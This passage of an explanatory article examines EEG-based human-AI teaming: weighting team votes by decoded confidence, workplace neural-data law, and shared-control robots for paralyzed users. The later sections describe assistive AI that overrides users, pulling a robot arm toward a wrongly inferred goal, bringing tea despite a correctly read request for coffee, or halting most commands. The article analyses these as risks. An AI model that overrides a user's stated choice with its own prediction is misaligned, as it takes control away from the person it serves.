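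Combining EEG with stated confidence looks more useful. Four people using the combined method scored 91.5%, about the same as eight people using stated confidence alone. By these figures, ignoring the button presses would beat the combined method only if about 40% of the AI's cues were wrong, and a team should probably turn off an AI that unreliable.

### Do brain signals escape the AI's influence?

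Baker and colleagues argue that when a person follows a wrong cue, the visual parts of the brain still register what the object is, and that the decoder detects this "truth signal". One piece of evidence is that targets and non-targets produced different average brain responses even when participants answered incorrectly.

However, the color of the marker could explain that difference, because on trials with wrong cues, every target had a blue marker and every non-target a red one. The EEG recordings were also timed from when the marker appeared, so they include the person's reaction to the AI's advice.

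Color alone doesn't explain the decoder's 68.3%. Most cues were right, so a decoder that had simply learned to read the color would usually have followed the wrong cues too. The decoder may have picked up something about the object itself, but several details make the result hard to interpret:

- The text describes activity at the front of the brain and over the motor areas as most important in dim light. The table of top features instead lists mainly visual areas at the back, about 0.27 seconds after the marker appeared.
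- The methods section describes a decoder that predicts whether a person's answer is right. It doesn't make clear how the researchers turned this into "target" or "non-target".
- The researchers applied each finished decoder to all of the person's usable trials. If these included trials used to train it, the reported accuracy is probably too high.
- On trials with wrong cues, the decoder's confidence had a negative correlation with accuracy (−0.24). Weighting by that confidence may therefore have given more influence to its worse answers.

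The size of the simulation doesn't resolve these problems. It covered all 24,310 possible teams of eight and produced more than 11.7 million team decisions, but all from the same 17 people. A few people with unusually clear signals could affect thousands of teams. The earlier studies also reused the same ten people in many overlapping groups, so their very small p-values overstate how well the results would apply to new people.

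### Fast and slow advice

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI assistants on the same kind of task. One gave its cue instantly and was right 78% of the time, while the other waited about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time. Seventeen people took part, and the researchers again simulated the teams afterward.

When the instant cue was wrong, people were right only 50.2% of the time. Teams of eight that weighted votes by response time scored 74.2%, and adding EEG raised this to 81.8%. When the delayed cue was wrong, people were right 61.1% of the time. Adding EEG raised the accuracy of four-person teams from 85.9% to 92.8%, but teams of eight already scored 100% without it.

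The researchers attribute the difference to timing, suggesting that people followed the instant cue without thinking, while the delay gave them time to form their own view. This is plausible, but the slow assistant was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of timing and accuracy. The perfect score also comes from very few situations. Each assistant gave cues on about 150 trials, so only around 15 of the delayed cues would have been wrong.

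The timing of the EEG also doesn't fit the researchers' explanation of how the decoder helped. They suggest that it detected a conflict between what people saw and the slow assistant's cue. But the recordings ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared, before even the earliest delayed cue, so they couldn't have captured any reaction to it.

That would make the signal independent of the AI on those trials, but a company could get the same independence without EEG by asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer. The study didn't compare EEG with asking people to answer first.

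### A stricter test

In September 2026, the same group published *Decoding Decision Correctness from EEG Under High Cognitive Workload in Virtual Reality* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which makes the decoder look much weaker. The study recorded 23 people doing a similar drone task and tested the decoder on people it hadn't been trained on. The decoder used only EEG from at least a tenth of a second before the button press, to avoid picking up the hand movement.

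In dim light, the decoder correctly classified 61.4% of answers as right or wrong. It recognized 64.8% of the right answers and 46.3% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 56%. The researchers compared the 61.4% with a chance level of 50%. But a decoder that labeled every answer as right would have scored 78%, because participants were right 78% of the time.

The researchers then looked at simulated teams whose votes were tied or nearly tied, where weights are most likely to matter. An unweighted vote was right about half the time on these trials.

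| Conditions and team size | Weighted by EEG | Weighted by stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dim light, 16 people | 88.2% | 99.4% |
| Daylight, 8 people | about 10% | 94.3% |

Stated confidence was better in both conditions, and EEG weighting was harmful in daylight. People were right 94% of the time in daylight, which left the decoder few errors to learn from, and it recognized only 12% of them. Random guessing would have left the score near 50%, so the score of 10% suggests that the decoder made consistent mistakes, perhaps on a small number of trials.

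The researchers argue for EEG mainly because it is available before a person answers, while stated confidence comes afterward. But a system can't count a vote until the person has cast it, so for weighting votes, EEG saves only the time needed to report confidence, at most two seconds in the 2021 experiments. Four buttons, for "sure" and "unsure" versions of each answer, might save most of that time without EEG. An earlier signal could be more useful for other purposes, such as calling in a second reviewer before the first has finished, but the study didn't test this.

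In the September study, weighting by response time worked badly on close votes because right answers took slightly longer than wrong ones (1.55 seconds versus 1.47). The earlier study, which compared fast and slow assistants, measured the gains from EEG against teams that used response time. Those gains might have been smaller against teams that used stated confidence.

### What employers could learn from the recordings

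To use these weights, a company would have to record its employees' brain activity while they work. The recordings could reveal more than confidence in one answer. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), algorithms paired with brain sensors can predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break.

Even if the company deleted the EEG and kept only the weights, it would have a record of how often each employee seemed unsure. A manager might use this record to judge performance, but it would be a poor measure, because the decoder in the September study would mark about 35% of an employee's right answers as wrong. Someone whose brain signals were hard to read could also lose influence over the team's decisions without being any worse at the job.

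In November 2025, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. A guide to it from three of UNESCO's national commissions lists the main conditions for using such technology at work:

- Employers should consult workers and decide on its use jointly with them.
- Each worker must actively opt in after receiving full information, and can opt out at any time.
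- Employers may not use the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, or collect it outside work.
- Employers may not share the data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

The recommendation isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy notes, so its effect depends on national laws and company policies. The guide also warns that workers may feel pressure to agree. This is a particular problem for team decisions, because a worker who refuses the EEG cap might seem to make the team less accurate.

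Bhattacharyya and colleagues' system could make it practical for workers to refuse a cap. It already combines estimates from different sources, as long as each one represents the chance that an answer is right. A worker who opted out could still vote, with a weight based on response time or stated confidence. But the company would need to check that all the estimates were calibrated in the same way, or people without caps might have too little influence. Because the recommendation covers some data that doesn't come from the nervous system, it could also apply to response times if the company used them to infer mental states.

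### Binding rules and their exceptions

The European Union's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban covers systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data (Lewis Silkin, 2025). It is unclear whether this includes a decoder that estimates how likely a reviewer's answer is to be right. Confidence in a judgement isn't obviously an emotion, but a system that also inferred stress or frustration from the same EEG would be much more likely to fall under the ban.

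The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos, in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission can still act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data. That power could help if a company misled people about what it collected, but it doesn't give workers a general right to refuse monitoring.

The Russian news agency APN (2026) reported in August 2026 that a California bill, AB 1883, would stop employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or recognize their emotional states, with fines of up to $500 per violation. The bill defines neural data as information measured directly from the nervous system, so it would treat an EEG recording differently from a response time.

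The bill as described has exceptions for safety and for some defense, aviation and space work, which are among the most likely uses of collaborative brain-computer interfaces. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the drone studies, and the patrol and outpost experiments simulated military tasks. The workers most likely to be asked to wear an EEG cap may therefore have the least protection under such a law, and would have to rely more on their employer's rules about consent and data use.

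## When the command itself comes from the brain

When a paralyzed person steers a cursor, wheelchair or robot arm with brain signals, the main uncertainty is about what the person wants. Asking the person helps less than usual, because the answer comes through the same noisy signal as the command.

Suppose a decoder picks the right one of four commands 61% of the time. The system then asks "did you mean this?" and reads a yes or no from the EEG with 74% accuracy. If the errors are independent, a command that gets a "yes" is right with probability (0.61 × 0.74) / (0.61 × 0.74 + 0.39 × 0.26), or about 82%. The system reads a "no" 45% of the time, and the user then has to start again. Fatigue could make both readings worse at once.

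### What it costs to ask

Those two accuracies come from versions of NOIR, a Stanford system for commanding a robot by EEG. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *NOIR*, describe how a user gives a command:

1. The objects on a screen flicker at different rates. The user looks at one for 10 seconds, and the visual part of the brain responds at the same rate.
2. The user chooses one of up to four actions by imagining a movement of the left hand, right hand or legs, or by resting.
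3. The user imagines further movements to steer a cursor to the exact spot for the action.
4. At each stage, the user can clench their jaw to reject the system's reading.

Three healthy people used the first version for household tasks such as wiping up a spill. Tasks took about 20 minutes on average, with 80% of that time spent on human decisions and decoding. When tasks failed, it was because people chose the wrong action or position. None failed because of a decoding error, since sensors detected the jaw clench almost perfectly.

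*NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved the decoding. If users reject every wrong reading and try again, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the accuracy.

| | First version | NOIR 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right object | 81% | 88% |
| Right action | 42% | 61% |
| Attempts per right action | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| EEG recorded per attempt | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| EEG recorded per right action | 12 seconds | 5 seconds |

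On three tasks, the average time fell from 14.7 to 8.3 minutes. But only one healthy person tested the new version, and the times for the old version match the averages published in 2023, so some of the difference may come from the person.

A system can also reduce the input it needs from a person by predicting their choices. After one demonstration of a task, NOIR 2.0 used GPT-4o to predict the next object and action, and 83% of its predictions were right. Combined with predictions of where to act, this cut the average human time per task only from 4.8 to 4.2 minutes, and pouring tea took longer than before.

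### Blending two commands

NOIR's users choose an action and the robot carries it out. In shared control, the user steers continuously, and the system mixes the user's command with its own. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, found that the mix should depend on the robot's confidence and on the particular user. Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues (2015), in *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation*, applied this to a robot arm controlled through brain implants:

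command = α × U + (1 − α) × A

U is the command decoded from the user, A is the command that would reach the goal the software inferred, and α is the user's share of control.

To infer the goal, the software assumes that people move fairly directly toward what they want. For each object, it calculates the detour: the distance traveled so far, plus the shortest remaining distance, minus the shortest distance from the start. Then:

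P(goal | path) is proportional to P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The user's share falls as the software's confidence I rises from 0 to 1:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(1 − I) + o))

The numbers a and o set how quickly control shifts. With a = 10 and o = 5, for example, the user has 95% of control when I is 0.2, 50% when it is 0.5, and 2% when it is 0.9. Muelling and colleagues therefore set a minimum share for each user. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) likewise caps the robot's share at 80%.

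Two people paralyzed in all four limbs tried to move blocks and a ball to a raised platform with the arm. Without help, neither succeeded in any of 15 trials. With help, the first succeeded in 13 of 15 and the second in 8 of 15. Both also rated the task as much easier with help.

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that blending two safe paths, one from the user and one from the robot, may produce an unsafe one. If the user steers left around a post and the robot steers right, an equal blend goes straight into it.

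### Confident about the wrong goal

Suppose the software has only a cup and a bowl on its list of possible goals, but the user wants a phone. The user's path toward the phone is a detour of 3 units for the cup and 8 for the bowl. The formula gives exp(−3) = 0.050 for the cup and exp(−8) = 0.0003 for the bowl. Neither object explains the path well, but the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the cup gets 99%.

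Say the phone is straight ahead, the cup is to the left, and each command has a speed of 10 centimeters per second. If the robot has 80% of the control, the arm moves left at 8 centimeters per second and forward at only 2. To cancel the leftward movement, the user would have to command 40 centimeters per second to the right, which may be impossible with a weak and noisy signal.

The error can also reinforce itself. In Muelling and colleagues' experiments, the robot's confidence depended on how far its hand had moved toward an object. As the robot pulls the hand toward the cup, its confidence rises and the user's share of control falls further.

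As a safeguard, Muelling and colleagues raised the user's share of control when the two commands differed greatly. *BlenDAgger* (2026) does the same, and also gives the user more control when their input is strong. This makes sense with a hand controller, because someone who pushes hard against the robot probably means it. With EEG, a strong opposing command may be a decoding error, and the rule would then give more weight to noise.

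Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, instead check whether the best goal explains the path at all. Leaving out a small constant that they add to the detour, their confidence measure is:

β = n / (2 × detour)

Here n is the number of time steps times the number of directions of movement, and the user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 100%. With n = 6, the cup's detour of 3 gives β = 1, so the user keeps full control. If the user were heading for the cup and the detour were only 0.3, β would be 10 and the robot would take 90% of the control.

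Eleven people tried this with a simulated arm and a keyboard. When the goal was on the system's list, the method did about as well as ordinary blending, and both were better than no help. When the goal wasn't on the list, people made smaller errors with less effort using the new method than using ordinary blending. In one task, ordinary blending pulled users to the wrong place and kept them from pouring out a cup. After five demonstrations, the system could add the new goal to its list.

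But Zurek and colleagues warn that a user with very noisy input who is heading for a known goal could look like someone with a new goal. Many EEG users have input this noisy, so the method might withdraw help from the people who need it most. It needs testing with real brain signals.

### The UCLA copilot

In September 2025, Lee and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) published a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of shared control with an EEG cap. A decoder turned the EEG signals into movements, while an AI "copilot" inferred the user's goal and helped to reach it. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no motor impairment and the fourth was paralyzed from the waist down. In separate tasks, they moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on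 each for half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks to set positions.

The copilot made the healthy participants 2.1 times as fast at reaching cursor targets and the paralyzed participant 3.9 times as fast, according to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The paralyzed participant couldn't complete the robot task without the copilot. With it, he had a 93% success rate and took about six and a half minutes.

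These are large gains, but they come from very few people. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), notes that there was only one patient and no control group, and that the tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life. The review lists unknown targets as a subject for future research, so we can infer little from the results about cases like the missing phone.

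The gains also reflect the combined performance of the person and the copilot. Once a rough signal points toward one of a few targets, a good copilot can do most of the remaining work. Replacing the EEG with random signals is one way to separate their contributions, because any success that remains doesn't come from the user.

### Halting when the signal is doubtful

Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, take a more cautious approach. Their system, GUARDIAN, checks each decoded command and halts the robot if any check fails. Three checks concern the signal:

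- **Entropy.** The decoder's probabilities must favor one command clearly enough. GUARDIAN first moves them toward an even split, to offset overconfidence. With one decoder's settings, a command at 90% passes and one at 70% fails, if the other three commands share the rest equally.
- **Artifacts.** Activity at the frequencies typical of muscle tension must not be far above the user's normal level.
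- **Oscillation.** The most likely command must not keep changing over the last ten readings, which cover a tenth of a second.

GUARDIAN then checks whether the robot can reach the object, whether its position is safe and whether the planned step is valid.

The test used 5,184 recorded trials from nine healthy people who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue. These four movements stood for the commands grasp, release, move and rotate, but nobody was controlling a robot. Kim and Parker Jones report a "safety rate", the share of trials in which GUARDIAN correctly halted a wrong command or allowed a right one. They don't report false stops separately, but the last two columns are calculated from their other figures.

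| Decoder | Commands decoded correctly | Trials halted | Safety rate | Right commands halted | Wrong commands allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 46% | 52% | 94% | about 2% of trials | about 4% of trials |
| Riemannian | 30% | 68% | 96% | about 1% | about 3% |
| Light CNN | 28% | 70% | 96% | about 1% | about 3% |
| RealIntent | 27% | 71% | 97% | less than 1% | about 2% |

The least accurate decoder has the highest safety rate, because most of its commands are wrong and halting them is correct. A monitor that halted every command would score 73% with RealIntent but be useless. With GUARDIAN, RealIntent's users would need about 3.5 attempts for each command the robot carried out, compared with about two for EEGNet's users.

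The low rate of false stops is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Three of the decoders were barely better than guessing among the four commands, which would be right 25% of the time. When EEGNet's average confidence was 93%, it was right only 51% of the time, and the entropy check relies on the same probabilities as that confidence score. One table gives a safety rate of 78% for EEGNet with a confidence threshold alone, while another gives at most 57%. The results need replication, preferably with people controlling a robot.

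Halting isn't always safe, either. A robot arm can probably stop above a table without causing harm, but a wheelchair that stops on a road crossing puts its user in danger.

### When help replaces the user's choice

A more ambitious proposal gives most of the task to an AI agent. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* argues that agents should be active partners rather than passive decoders. Brain signals carry little information per minute, and 15% to 30% of users can't gain reliable control even after long training. An agent could work out a general goal, plan the steps and ask the user yes-or-no questions. The user would then need to send far fewer signals than if they spelled out or steered every step.

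The paper also considers the objection that this turns users into supervisors who have to watch for plausible mistakes by the agent and correct them through a very limited channel. It proposes that agents state their confidence, ask when a signal is ambiguous and learn from corrections. These are reasonable aims, but they depend on the accurate confidence scores and readable answers that EEG systems often lack.

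An agent can become more accurate by giving less weight to the user's commands. Suppose someone has tea on 90% of mornings and coffee on the rest, and a decoder reads either request correctly 80% of the time. An agent that always brings tea is right 90% of the time, while one that follows the decoder is right 80% of the time. If the decoder reads "coffee", the chance that the user wants coffee is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. The agent that makes the fewest errors will therefore bring tea, even when the user asked for coffee and the decoder read the request correctly.

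A second, independent reading of "coffee" would raise the chance to 64%. The user can still get coffee, but an unusual choice takes more effort than a usual one. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, so developers should report success on unusual requests separately.

Some users may prefer control even if it makes them slower. *SAPS* (2026) describes a man with quadriplegia who had extensive experience with joysticks and robots. He ranked direct control above every form of shared control, both in simulation and with a real robot. He had no training with the shared system, so practice might change his view, but developers shouldn't assume that users want the most efficient setting.

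The Brain-Agent Collaboration paper proposes measuring control by the share of interactions in which users override or challenge the agent. A high rate is meant to show that users are checking the agent, but it could also mean that the agent is often wrong. A low rate could mean that users can't communicate an objection. Decoder errors also affect the rate. If the decoder misreads one "yes" in five, the rate will be 20% for a user who never disagreed.

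### Ways to say no

A veto works best when it uses a different channel from the command, because the two are then less likely to fail together. An error-related potential needs no movement, but it comes from the same EEG as the command. NOIR's jaw clench was much more reliable. In *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, people with and without paralysis used EEG to start closing a motorized hand support, which took about two seconds, and a short sideways eye movement to stop it.

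Eye movements can also improve the command. The review *EEG hybrid brain-computer interfaces* describes a study of four people with tetraplegia in which adding eye movements raised accuracy from 59% to 81%. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Dossa and colleagues (2026) use gaze to select the object and EEG only to select the action. However, people who can't reliably move their eyes or jaw would get none of these benefits, and they may need a brain interface most.

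The user also has to know what to veto. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that a direct movement toward one object may look like a movement toward its neighbor. It proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its inferred goal obvious. A slightly longer path could then give the user time to object before the robot reaches the wrong object.

### When the signals drift

A decoder that works one day may work badly the next because the electrodes sit differently or the user is tired. The recordings in the GUARDIAN study came from two sessions on different days, and Kim and Parker Jones split the data along session boundaries. The four decoders' average accuracy fell from 56% on the data used to monitor training to 33% on the test data.

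Accuracy also fell within a session, from 48% to 43% over 50 minutes, while average confidence fell only from 61% to 59%. GUARDIAN's safety rate, the main safety figure, rose from 93.8% to 95.2%. But GUARDIAN also went from halting in 49% of trials to 58%, so the robot would have responded to the user less and less.

Implants can be steadier. In *An Electrocorticographic Brain Interface in an Individual with Tetraplegia*, one person controlled a cursor through electrodes on the surface of the brain. Researchers adjusted the decoder on three of 11 training days, and its settings otherwise stayed fairly constant. In the last session, the participant hit 87% of the targets. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person over less than two weeks, and Muelling and colleagues note that signals from implants can degrade over time.

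The usual remedy is to recalibrate. NOIR's users spent 10 minutes imagining movements on request, but the first version's accuracy at choosing actions fell from 58% during calibration to 42% during the tasks. The UCLA decoder can adjust itself to the user, which is easier in a laboratory, where the researchers know which target the user is aiming for. At home, the system might have only the copilot's guess. If the copilot keeps guessing "cup" when the user is reaching for the phone, and the system treats that guess as correct, it could train the decoder to read the signal for the phone as "cup". A few practice targets each day would take some of the user's time but give the decoder correct answers that didn't come from the copilot.
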